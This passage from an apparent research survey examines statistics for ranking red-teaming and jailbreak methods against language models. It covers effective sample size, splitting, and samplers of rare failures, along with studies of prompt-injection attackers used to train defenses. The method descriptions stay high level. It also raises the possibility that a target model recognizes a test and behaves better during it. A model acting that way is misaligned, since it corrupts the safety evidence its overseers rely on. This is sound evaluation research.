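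This works because the chain's state is a prompt together with its estimate. The chain visits each such pair in proportion to the product of p(x), the probability of getting that estimate, and the estimate itself. Summing over all possible estimates for one prompt replaces the estimate with its average, h(x), so the chain visits prompts in proportion to p(x)h(x). Re-estimating the current prompt at every step breaks this argument and generally changes the stationary distribution.

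Using estimated hit probabilities increases τ. When a prompt's estimate is too high by chance, the chain rejects most proposals and stays at that prompt. More queries per step make such overestimates rarer but use more of the budget. The table gives exact values for a simple case in which every prompt has a 10% hit probability and every proposal is a fresh prompt from the reference distribution. In this case, a chain using exact hit probabilities would accept every proposal, and any feature of the prompt would have a τ of 1.

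| Queries per step, K | τ | Target queries per effective sample | Cost if writing a prompt also costs 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 209 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 26 | 78 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 34 | 67 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 48 | 72 |

If only target queries count toward the cost, one query per step is best. In 2017 Luke Bornn and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a closely related method, in which the estimate is also a share of successful simulations. If an attacker model writes each prompt and this costs as much as ten target queries, about ten queries per step is best. A tester can therefore improve ESS per query while making the run more expensive.

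In the simple case, drawing fresh prompts and keeping only the hits takes 10 queries per independent hit, about half of the 19 that the best Metropolis–Hastings chain in the table needs. Metropolis–Hastings can save queries only if edits of a successful prompt succeed much more often than fresh prompts do.

### Wu and Hilton, and what followed

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) avoided the noise by always taking the model's most probable next token. The paper introduced *low-probability estimation* for language models, the task of estimating the probability, over a given distribution of inputs, of an output that random sampling would almost never produce.

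"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers and eight distributions of random inputs. Each combination of model and distribution had 256 chosen output tokens, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 as measured on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each method was given 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. One method, Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling, changes an input one token at a time and favors inputs that give the chosen output token a high score. It discards the samples from a warm-up period and uses importance weights on the rest to correct for favoring those inputs.

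The ESS of such a run has to account for both the weights and the autocorrelation. Let Zᵢ = wᵢ(Yᵢ − ĥ), where ĥ is the weighted hit rate, and let τ_Z be the autocorrelation time of Z. Then

Var(ĥ) ≈ τ_Z · ΣZᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)²

and dividing ĥ(1 − ĥ) by this variance gives the ESS, which reduces to n/τ when all weights are equal. The formula cannot help if the run contains no hits. Wu and Hilton report that many of their methods often returned an estimate of zero, and they point out that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an input that triggers the behavior.

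Some later work keeps the input random. RareTrap, by Eshra and colleagues, works through an ordinary interface, and Parulekar and Liu's method, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), searches a model's internal activations. Other work fixes the prompt and studies random responses to it, as Angell and colleagues do with an altered model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) examines unusual completions by a small story-writing model, combining samples from versions of its output distribution biased to different degrees. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) adjusts the model's parameters until the rare event becomes common, and then reweights.

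### Splitting a rare event into levels

Splitting dates from the 1950s, according to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015). It estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking the event into a series of more common ones, each conditional on the last, and multiplying their probabilities.

In one run of RareTrap, Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, writes at least 6,000 tokens in answer to a prompt from their reference distribution. They sent 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 492 tokens. The 100 prompts behind those responses became seeds for Metropolis–Hastings chains that rejected any prompt with a response shorter than 492 tokens, and 900 new queries brought the set back to 1,000. They repeated this step twice, raising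 the cutoff to 1,022 tokens and then to 2,243. In the fourth set, 23.3% of responses had at least 6,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about one in 4,300. The run took 3,700 queries, and that many random prompts would have produced 0.9 such responses on average.

Sonnet sampled its responses in this run, so the same prompt could get different responses. The method still works if each chain keeps a prompt and its response together, which is the pseudo-marginal method with one query per step. The estimate then averages over both the prompts and the randomness in Sonnet's responses.

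If every draw within a set were independent, the relative variance of the estimate would be the sum of (1 − pⱼ)/(1,000pⱼ) over the four levels, where pⱼ is the share of draws that passes level j. The sum is 0.030, which gives a relative error of 17%. Random sampling would need about 142,000 queries to match that error, so ESS per query would be 38.

The draws are not independent, because each set after the first comes from 100 seeds. Each seed starts a chain of ten draws that differ by small edits, and a rejected edit repeats the previous prompt exactly. If the average correlation within a chain were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 at every level after the first. The relative error would then be 36%, and ESS per query would be 9. These estimates are optimistic, because seeds in later levels may also be edits of one another.

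Copying creates the same problem in *particle methods* such as sequential Monte Carlo, because two copies share all their text up to the point where they separate. The usual weight formula doesn't account for this shared text, but a low ESS can still be a warning sign. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* reports that a low minimum ESS during a run strongly predicts failure on math and coding problems.

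Repeating the whole run with new random seeds, as for short runs of edits, accounts for every source of correlation. The ESS is then h(1 − h) divided by the variance of the estimates across runs. Eshra and colleagues repeated four configurations five times each, and the averages agreed with direct sampling. Five runs can reveal a large bias, but a variance estimated from them has a relative error of about 71%, even if the estimates are normally distributed.

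An error that all the runs share also doesn't show up in the variance across runs. Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a distribution they fitted to a small model's activations, and they note that the estimate is unbiased only to the extent that the fit is right. If the fit is wrong, the runs could agree closely on the wrong probability, and the ESS would be high.

**Weighted Ensemble.** *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful data on this question because it reports both kinds of ESS. The method starts N responses to one prompt, each with a weight of 1/N. After every few tokens, it sorts the partial responses into bins and gives each bin about the same number of continuations. Copies within a bin share the bin's total weight equally. The final estimate is the total weight of the hits.

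They prove that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, though its variance depends heavily on that choice. Since N responses advance together, a run generates as many tokens as N ordinary responses. Keeping N constant also fits a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and colleagues. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) summarizes that analysis as showing that the number of copies affects both variance and computation, and that the population should stay stable across levels.

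In one test, a small story-writing model had a 1.24 in 100,000 chance of giving a toxic continuation to an innocent opening. Each method had a budget of 14,336 responses per run, and Liu and colleagues report results over 40 runs. One competing method was *twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, a particle method from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) that learns to predict which partial texts will end in the desired way. The other was the altered-model method of Angell and colleagues.

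| Method | ESS from the weights | Runs that estimated zero | ESS per response from variance across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 4,085 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, bins by toxicity score | 751 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, bins by internal state, then score | 752 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 732 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Importance sampling from an altered model | 747 | 10.9% | 0.63 |

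The last column shows what Liu and colleagues call the gain over direct sampling, which they report only for their own method. The figures for the other two methods come from applying the same formula to their published standard deviations.

The two versions of ESS give opposite results. Random bins have by far the highest ESS when it is calculated from weights and the lowest when it is calculated from variance across runs. They keep the weights nearly equal, which raises the weight-based ESS, but they do nothing to find hits. Liu and colleagues describe their ESS as a count of effective rare-event samples, but at a hit rate of 0.1%, a run with random bins could have contained only about 14 hits, so the ESS of 4,085 must also count harmless responses.

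The values in the last column are also rough. A variance from 40 runs has a relative error of at least 23%, and the 0.18 depends on the few runs that found any hit. At this budget, direct sampling, whose gain is 1 by definition, would have returned zero in 84% of runs, compared with 2.9% for the best version of Weighted Ensemble. A gain of 2.16 does not reflect that improvement.

The advantage is much less clear for jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B, where each run had 1,024 responses. In three categories of harm, the reference failure rates were 2.59%, 3.79% and 0.25%. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the version with internal states has an ESS per response of about 0.9, 0.6 and 5.3. With only five runs per category, none of these is distinguishable from 1. Splitting may be unnecessary when failures are this common.

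An earlier 2026 paper by four of the five researchers, on adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo, combined levels with learned predictions. They now class that method among those that need a separately learned sampling distribution. Weighted Ensemble doesn't need one, but it has to continue partial responses, and its best version uses the model's internal states, so it suits developers better than outsiders.

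### Searches that never settle

Most well-known red-teaming methods are searches, which are supposed to change as they run. GCG, for example, takes the best-scoring edit from each batch. BayesPrompt ran a version of GCG on the same objective as its Metropolis–Hastings chain. The chain keeps sampling questions in proportion to π, while GCG searches for a single best question.

Software will still return a value of τ for such a run. Suppose an attacker's hit rate is 2% for the first 500 attempts and 40% for the next 500, and that attempts are otherwise independent. The average hit rate is 21%, which doesn't match the attacker's rate in either phase. The jump between phases makes nearby results look correlated. Summing the sample autocorrelations over 10 lags gives a τ of about 5, and summing over 50 lags gives about 21, so the ESS appears to be 190 or 47. But if the tester repeated the whole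 run many times, the averages would vary so little that the ESS would be about 1,280. It exceeds 1,000 because every run contains exactly 500 attempts from each phase.

Stopping at the first hit causes a different error. With independent attempts and a true hit rate of 10%, a run that stops after N attempts has an observed hit rate of 1/N. The average of these rates over many runs is 26%, because short runs count as much as long ones. Dividing total hits by total queries gives the correct 10%, but only if the hit rate stays constant, which is unlikely when an attacker learns from each refusal.

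Independent restarts give a valid ESS for any search, including one with memory, if the tester treats each whole search as one draw and uses the variance across runs. The ESS then describes how precisely the runs estimate the average result of a search of that length from that starting point, rather than the method's long-run hit rate. A search with twice the budget needs its own restarts. For methods that stop at the first hit, the natural quantity to average is the number of queries until that hit. Each run gives one independent observation of it, so if runs take 50 queries on average, the ESS per query is 0.02.

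**Freezing the attacker.** After training, the tester can stop updating the attacker and draw new prompts from it without feeding results back. If each prompt is a fresh draw, τ is 1 again. The average now measures how often this particular attacker succeeds, so it excludes failures found during training, although the training queries still count toward the query total. The prompts also follow the attacker's own distribution rather than the failure distribution, unless the tester can compute importance weights to correct for the difference. Even then, training can narrow the attacker to one kind of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* therefore combines a push toward the rare event with a penalty meant to preserve the different ways it can happen.

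Samples from a trained attacker stay useful only while the definition of a hit stays the same. In another test on the story-writing model, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true failure rate from 4.39 to 28.9 in 100,000. Estimates from the old samples were then 61% too low for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 58% too low for the altered model, because both methods had steered their sampling toward the old, narrower set of failures. Weighted Ensemble draws every token from the original model. With bins based on internal states, its old samples gave the new rate to within about 2%.

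## Whether a higher score means a better method

The case for ranking methods by ESS per query is a short deduction from four premises:

1. The methods sample the same distribution of attempts.
2. The run has visited every important kind of failure.
3. The test function captures what matters to the tester.
4. The tester wants to describe the target's failures, and would not be content with finding one.

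Methods that share a distribution also share σ², the variance of a single attempt. After C queries, the estimated average from a method with score e has variance σ²/(eC), so doubling the score halves the variance. With a 10% hit rate and 10,000 queries, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points at a score of 0.1 and 1.3 points at a score of 0.05.

The deduction is sound for a stationary run with a well-estimated τ. The doubtful part is how often the premises are true in red-teaming.

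### Many samples of the wrong distribution

A method can collect independent hits quickly and still give a distorted picture of how the target fails. PosteriorBench, which Xun and colleagues released in November 2026, can measure this distortion because the true distribution of failures is known. They had Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, answer each of 20 short prompts 50 million times. A text search then labeled the billion responses for seven behaviors, such as swearing, using a Chinese character or mentioning goblins. These stand in for more serious behaviors that are harder to label. Each of the 21 tasks pairs a prompt with a behavior, whose probability ranges across tasks from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. The hits among the billion responses are exact draws from the failure distribution.

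For each task, a method builds a sampler that must show the behavior in at least 10% of its responses. Xun and colleagues count the construction cost in inferences. Generating a response, computing its probability and taking a training step on it each count as one. They then compare the distribution of the sampler's hits, q(y | S), with the failure distribution, p(y | S), by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in both directions:

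forward KL = average of ln[p(y | S)/q(y | S)] over true failures

reverse KL = average of ln[q(y | S)/p(y | S)] over the sampler's hits

Forward KL is high when the sampler misses failures that the target produces, and reverse KL is high when the sampler finds failures that the target would rarely produce. A perfect sampler scores zero on both. One missed failure could make forward KL infinite, so each response can add at most 50 before averaging.

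The low-compute methods write a system prompt or add a fixed vector to the model's internal activations (steering). They stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences, still far from the failure distribution. Fine-tuning the model on true failures kept improving and caught up with them after about a million inferences. Most of those inferences go toward finding failures to train on. Of a million inferences, about 750,000 generate ordinary responses, which contain about eight failures on the rarest task. Five training methods from earlier work try to reduce this search by learning from their own samples, but none was more efficient than plain fine-tuning.

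Xun and colleagues do not report an ESS, but their samplers draw each response independently, so τ is 1 for all of them. If we count only the hits, which suits rare failures, ESS per query equals the hit rate after the sampler is built. The table shows four samplers on one task, where the prompt asks for a book review and the target behavior is using an em dash. The unaltered model uses one in 2.5% of its responses.

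| Sampler | Effective hits per query | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt with the highest hit rate | 0.99 | 23.0 | 32.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own samples (GFlowNet) | 0.95 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Steering | 0.19 | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| Fine-tuning on true failures | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The system prompt has the best score and the worst divergence. It tells the model to put dashes around section headings, and the sample response follows that template, which the model would rarely use otherwise. The responses are at most 50 tokens long, so a reverse KL of 32.9 means the prompt makes each token of its hits about twice as probable as in the failure distribution, and these factors multiply. The GFlowNet row combines a high score with a low divergence, so the score does not distinguish the two samplers.

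The system prompt has the highest score, but it is far worse than the unaltered model for estimating the behavior's frequency by importance sampling. The number of draws needed is roughly e^(forward KL) divided by the hit rate, which is about ten billion for the system prompt and 40 for the unaltered model, whose forward KL is zero.

Xun and colleagues estimated frequencies from 960 independent draws per sampler across all tasks and methods, so every estimate has the same ESS under n/τ. Their error had a rank correlation of 0.90 with forward KL. On average, the best prompt-based methods were still off by a factor of 20 to 90 after they stopped improving, and fine-tuning at its largest budget was off by a factor of about four. Most high-divergence samplers underestimated the frequency, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

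These results come from a small model answering fixed prompts, whereas most red-teamers vary the prompt. In smaller tests on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, the low-compute methods also stayed far from the failure distribution. On two behaviors that needed a language model as judge and allowed much longer responses, every method did worse than on the main benchmark, partly because KL adds up over tokens. A method can therefore produce many effective samples of the wrong distribution, and this problem doesn't seem limited to the benchmark's simplest tasks.

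Statisticians had the same problem when they began using approximate Markov chain samplers, which give up exactness for speed. *Measuring Sample Quality with Stein's Method* (Gorham and Mackey, 2015) points out that ESS does not account for the resulting bias. In an example in *Stein's Method Meets Computational Statistics* (2021), choosing a sampler's step size by ESS makes the steps too large and the samples far too spread out.

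One defense of fast, biased methods is that bias matters little when the budget is small. The mean squared error of an average is

σ²/(eC) + b²

where b is the bias. Suppose σ² is 0.09, an exact method has a score of 1/19, and a faster method has a score of 1/2 and a bias of two percentage points. The faster method has the smaller error up to about 3,800 queries. Beyond that the exact method is better, because further queries do nothing to reduce the bias. A tester can only use this argument with some idea of how large b is.

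The better reply is to publish a divergence next to the ESS. Xun and colleagues found that a tester can compare samplers by reverse KL without having any true failures, because

ln(hit rate) + average of ln[p(y)/q(y)] over the sampler's hits

estimates ln p(S) minus the reverse KL, and ln p(S) is the same for every sampler. The sampler with the highest value is therefore the closest in this direction. When they used a refined version of this signal to choose among candidate system prompts, with 16 responses per candidate, it did better than every other signal they tried. Of three signals that they compared on 108 prompt–behavior pairs, choosing by hit rate gave the highest divergence.

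A sampler can have a low reverse KL and still miss most failures. If it perfectly reproduced one type of failure that makes up 10% of all failures, and produced nothing else, its reverse KL would be only 2.3. Its forward KL would be about 45 out of a possible 50, but estimating forward KL requires true failures, which are hard to obtain. Estimating either KL also requires the target's probabilities, which outsiders seldom get.

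Gorham and Mackey's remedy is to measure the largest error over a large class of test functions whose true averages are known to be zero. This requires a smooth density on a continuous space, so it does not carry over directly to text. *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels* (Gorham and Mackey, 2017) also proves that, in three or more dimensions, several common versions of this measure can approach zero even when the sample does not converge to the right distribution.

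Testers who cannot measure divergence can at least agree on one target distribution in advance and compare only methods that sample from it or reweight their samples to it. This restores the premise that the methods share a target, but it excludes most popular attacks.

### Failures the run never reached

A method with the right stationary distribution can still miss half of it in a finite run. Suppose the target has two equally common families of failure, and an attacker that edits one prompt at a time switches between them with probability 0.0005 at each step. Within a family, attempts are independent. The hit rate is 10% in the first family and 30% in the second, so the long-run hit rate is 20%.

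The indicator of the attacker's current family has a lag-one correlation of 0.999 and a τ of 1,999. A run of 1,000 attempts has a 61% chance of never switching families. If the run stays in the first family, the hits look independent, the estimated τ is close to 1, and the ESS is close to 1,000. The tester would report a hit rate of about 10%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 12%. That estimate is ten percentage points too low, an error equal to the standard error from only 16 independent attempts.

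Computing ESS for more test functions does not help, because the family indicator never changes during such a run. A list of failure types is worth keeping because it lets a tester see which ones are absent, but it cannot contain types that nobody has thought of.

*MCMC Can See Can't See* (2026) proves a general version of this limit: no finite set of diagnostics can certify that a chain has converged. Loosely speaking, each diagnostic checks the chain in one direction, and the chain can be wrong in a direction that none of them covers. In one of the paper's examples, several chains all miss one of the distribution's two peaks but still pass common thresholds after 20,000 steps each, including an ESS above 200.

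Starting the attacker from many different prompts is a better answer. If a starting prompt is equally likely to land in either family, four runs have a 12.5% chance of all starting in the same one, and ten runs have a 0.2% chance. If the runs disagree, that does not show whether they are stuck or slow, because, as *The MCMC convergence graph* (2026) explains, chains stuck in separate regions can look the same as slow chains.

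How well this works depends on where the runs begin. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) gives an example in which two chains started at one peak and two at another, and plots showed that they disagreed. When all four started at the same peak, standard checks gave no sign of trouble, although high autocorrelation made the ESS low. In red-teaming, if only 5% of starting prompts led to the second family, four runs would all miss it at the start 81% of the time, and a 95% chance of at least one run starting there would take 59 runs. Those figures assume that the starting prompts are chosen independently, so variations on one person's idea would not count as separate starts.

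The Good–Turing estimator, from the 1950s, estimates the total probability of the types not yet seen. For independent draws, the estimate is the share of draws whose type has appeared exactly once. If 1,000 independent hits include 30 types seen once each, the unseen types have a total probability of about 3%. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) note in *Just Wing It* that the estimator is biased for a Markov chain. The bias can be large. In the run that never leaves the first family, that family appears 1,000 times and no family appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although the true unseen share is one half.

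Pananjady and colleagues developed a corrected version for Markov chains whose error is roughly proportional to the mixing time divided by the length of the run. The mixing time is the number of steps before the chain's state barely depends on where it started, which is on the order of 1,000 for the two families. The correction is therefore of little use in a run of 1,000 attempts. It could help when a run is many mixing times long but there are so many failure types that most have not yet turned up.

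### When the successes repeat one technique

A tester can also find every kind of failure and still average the wrong quantity. The clearest evidence comes from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether successful attacks make good training data for a defense. The attacks were *prompt injections*, instructions hidden in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Developers commonly run an automated attacker against their own agent, save the injections that work, and retrain the agent to ignore them.

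The study compared two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer. On 560 practice tasks, PISmith hijacked Qwen3-4B at least once in 69% of tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained copies of the model on each collection and tested them against three unfamiliar attacks, two of which could adapt over about 250 attempts per task. The most successful of the three attacks hijacked the model trained on PISmith's injections in 47.5% of 40 test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

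They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second way of retraining, supervised fine-tuning. They also tested their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, which receives an extra reward when a successful injection uses a new technique. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the worst attack hijacked.

| Model and retraining | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE-Red's injections |
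|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |

He and colleagues attribute the results partly to repetition. Once an attacker finds a technique that works, it earns more reward by applying that technique to further tasks than by looking for another. PISmith and RL-Hammer both reward variety, but in the text rather than the technique. The RL-Hammer paper had reported that its attacker could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words.

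To test the explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the technique in each successful injection and reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring components. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how completely those components accounted for unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer's score leveled off early in training, at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell slightly after the first 50 of 250 training steps. PIPETTE-Red reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

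The choice of test function would strongly affect ESS here. Rephrased injections could look nearly independent when measured on wording but be almost complete repeats when measured on technique. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that one collection of 7,132 injections falls evenly into five techniques and another of 4,282 into ten, and that the model learns the same thing from all injections that use the same technique. The formula for grouped attempts with r = 1 would then give the larger collection an ESS of 5 and the smaller one an ESS of 10.

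The evidence that PISmith's larger collections led to a weaker defense is thinner than it looks from the headline numbers. PISmith's injections gave the worse result in three of the four settings, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. The third, 19 tasks against 11, is about 1.9 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent samples. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the percentages describe known weak spots. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked their technique scores against human labels and that they have not shown that repetition is the only cause. PIPETTE-Red's advantage is more consistent, since it came first in all four settings, but its collections were also the largest.

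PIPETTE-Red collected 8,299 working injections from Qwen, more than PISmith did, so rewarding new techniques did not reduce the number of successes.

The tester could include an indicator for each technique in the search for the slowest test function, and publish the lowest ESS found. The tester should choose the functions before the run, because it would be easy to find a flattering one afterward. The lowest ESS would then expose an attacker that rewords one idea thousands of times, provided the labels are reliable and the run includes at least two techniques. But no ESS directly measures how well a model resists attacks after retraining, because that resistance is not an average over the training attacks. A defender probably needs a few examples of every technique more than a precise estimate of how common each one is.

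### Finding one failure

A developer deciding whether to delay a release may need only one serious failure. For a two-state chain, let a be the chance of moving from a miss to a hit and b the chance of moving from a hit to a miss. The average wait for a hit after a miss is 1/a queries, while τ depends on both chances:

τ = (2 − a − b)/(a + b)

| Miss to hit, a | Hit to miss, b | Hit rate | τ | ESS per query | Average queries from a miss to the first hit |
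|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% | 49 | 0.020 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 19 | 0.053 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The chain with the lowest score finds its first hit in half the time the other two take. Those two take equally long, but their scores differ by a factor of 19. They differ only in how soon the attacker loses a successful prompt after finding it. Ranking methods by ESS per query would therefore reward attackers for leaving a hit quickly, which makes the next result less predictable but doesn't help them find the first hit sooner.

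There is a good reply to this objection, at least for two-state chains. Rearranging the formulas gives

average wait = (τ + 1)/(2h)

where h is the hit rate. Between two chains with the same hit rate, the one with the higher ESS per query also finds its first hit sooner. The rankings conflict in the table because the hit rates are 50%, 10% and 1%, which means that the chains are not sampling the same distribution of attempts. Much of the objection is therefore the problem of unequal distributions again. More complicated attackers need not obey this formula, and a tester who wants a first failure should simply measure the wait.

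The conflict also matters less in a long project. Estimating the hit rate to within five percentage points takes about 19,600 queries with the 50% chain and 2,700 with the 10% chain, so a difference of 50 queries in reaching the first hit is negligible. But if the tester wants a standard error equal to a tenth of the hit rate, the 50% chain again has the advantage, needing 4,900 queries compared with 17,100 for the 10% chain.

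### Evidence that a model is safe

Developers also use red-teaming results to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Kaur shows that the strength of this evidence depends on how the method would behave on other models. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-teaming campaign draws a harmful output from a model whose risk is unacceptable, and q₀ the chance that it does so with a model whose risk is acceptable. If a campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

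(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

If a campaign has a q₁ = 0.9 chance of finding harm in an unsafe model and a q₀ = 0.1 chance in a safe one, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1/9, so even odds fall to 1 to 9. In Kaur's example, a fixed benchmark whose prompts elicit harm from an unsafe model once in 1,000 tries, and from a safe one half as often, would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide as much evidence. If both chances are 0.9, the factor is 1, so finding nothing provides no evidence despite the method's high success rate. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, five independent campaigns that find nothing provide slightly less evidence than one such campaign with 0.9 and 0.1.

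The same reasoning applies to a campaign that succeeds, with a factor of q₁/q₀. This is 9 in the first case but only 1.06 when the chances are 0.9 and 0.85, so success with an attack that breaks almost every model is little evidence about which ones are dangerous.

ESS per query cannot show whether a method separates safe models from unsafe ones, because a tester computes it from a single target. A method that draws independent attempts gets the highest score that independence allows, even if it cannot separate them. The attack success rate has the same limitation, since it estimates something like q₁ but not q₀.

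The precision of a high ESS can make up for weak discrimination when the tester measures a rate and does not just record whether the campaign found anything. Suppose 90% and 85% are hit rates per attempt on unsafe and safe models. With an ESS of 400, the standard error is between 1.5 and 1.8 percentage points, so the two rates are about three standard errors apart. A higher ESS would shrink the standard error and make the rates easier to tell apart. If the rates are equal, no amount of sampling will distinguish the models. Kaur also allows that a reproduced harmful output settles the narrower question of whether the model can produce that output, regardless of q₀.

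The practical remedy is a *positive control*, in which the tester runs the same method on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and publishes how often it succeeds. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate. The chance of success on an acceptable model, q₀, is harder to measure because someone must first establish that the model is acceptable, but an upper limit on q₀ is enough to set a lower limit on the strength of the evidence. Kaur worries most about a target that recognizes a test and behaves better during it than the reference model did. The control would then overstate q₁, and a campaign that found nothing would deserve less weight than the formula gives it.

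## Whether rankings hold across budgets, judges and target models

The evidence on how rankings of methods change with the budget, judge and target model comes from measures other than ESS per query, mainly the attack success rate (ASR), the average number of queries up to the first hit, and the error of an estimated failure probability. Rankings by ESS per query could be more or less stable. For example, random resampling draws each prompt independently, so its ESS per query on any one request is 1 for every target, provided the tester doesn't stop at the first hit. But its ASR ranges from 54.5% to 96% across five targets in one comparison described below.

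A method's hit rate and its autocorrelation time τ both depend on how the target responds to the method's prompts. If rankings by success rate change from one target to the next, rankings by ESS per query may also change.

### The same methods at different budgets

*Fair ASR* (He et al.) compares 11 attacks on five target models, allowing at most 100 target calls per request and counting calls to the attacker model separately. Two of the attacks, TAP and Best-of-N, swap ranks as the budget grows. TAP, a tree search, spreads its queries over several candidate prompts and continues from the most promising ones. Best-of-N resamples at random and uses no attacker model. On 200 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, TAP has the higher success rate after five calls (60.5% versus 43.5%) but the lower one after 100 (91.5% versus 96.0%).

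If we treat the two results at each budget as independent samples, TAP's early lead is about 3.5 standard errors and its later deficit about 1.9, so the later result is less certain. But best-of-N also overtakes TAP on another benchmark, JailbreakBench, when results are averaged over all five targets. TAP leads by 36.4% to 27.2% after five calls, the two are level at 59.6% after 30, and best-of-N leads by 78.6% to 71.6% after 100. A plausible reason is that success at a small budget comes mostly from easy requests, while differences at a large budget come from the hard ones that remain.

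PAIR's rank changes more with budget. In the same averages, it is last of eight methods after one call, third after five and sixth after 100. ReNeLLM is first at every budget, but it may rewrite a prompt several times before sending it and makes heavy use of its attacker model. To succeed on 60% of JailbreakBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call and about 17 attacker calls per request, while PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls but only about seven attacker calls.

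Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B by changing how many attempts each one got. With one response per request, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of 50 requests, while a rewriting attack that ran five separate searches of up to five responses each succeeded on 64%. When the researchers gave DeepInception five responses per request and cut the rewriting attack to a single search of up to five, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack had both fewer queries and fewer starting points in the second comparison, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Nobody repeated the runs to see how much the rates vary by chance.

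ESS per query should be less sensitive to the budget, because τ does not depend on the length of a stationary run. But setup queries can still reverse a ranking, and many red-teaming runs are too short for n/τ to be accurate.

### Eight methods on five target models

He and colleagues report the average number of target calls per request for eight of their methods, counting 100 calls for any request on which a method never succeeds. The table gives these averages for three targets on HarmBench, with each method's rank in parentheses. The last two columns give d², the squared difference between a method's ranks on two targets.

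| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | gpt-oss-120b | d², 8B and 70B | d², 8B and gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 2.5 (1) | 2.7 (1) | 7.1 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| TAP | 16.2 (2) | 10.9 (2) | 85.7 (4) | 0 | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 17.9 (3) | 16.2 (3) | 100.0 (8) | 0 | 25 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 22.7 (4) | 21.6 (4) | 89.4 (6) | 0 | 4 |
| Best-of-N | 27.4 (5) | 23.0 (5) | 60.9 (2) | 0 | 9 |
| PAIR | 28.5 (6) | 32.8 (7) | 78.8 (3) | 1 | 9 |
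| GPTFuzzer | 30.8 (7) | 27.1 (6) | 88.7 (5) | 1 | 4 |
| AutoDAN | 77.6 (8) | 68.4 (8) | 93.0 (7) | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | | | | 2 | 56 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For m methods without ties, it is

1 − 6Σd² / [m(m² − 1)]

We calculated rank correlations across the eight methods, which the paper does not report. The correlation is 1 − 12/504 = 0.98 between the two Llama models and 1 − 336/504 = 0.33 between Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-120b. The denominator for eight methods is 8 × 63 = 504.

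The agreement between Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-120b comes entirely from ReNeLLM, which ranks first on all five targets. Without it, the correlation is exactly zero, because 6Σd² is still 6 × 56 = 336 and the denominator falls to 7 × 48 = 336. Rainbow Teaming had no success against gpt-oss-120b on these requests, and leaving it out instead of ReNeLLM raises the correlation to 0.61. On JailbreakBench, where Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 47% of requests to gpt-oss-120b, the correlation across all eight methods is 0.62.

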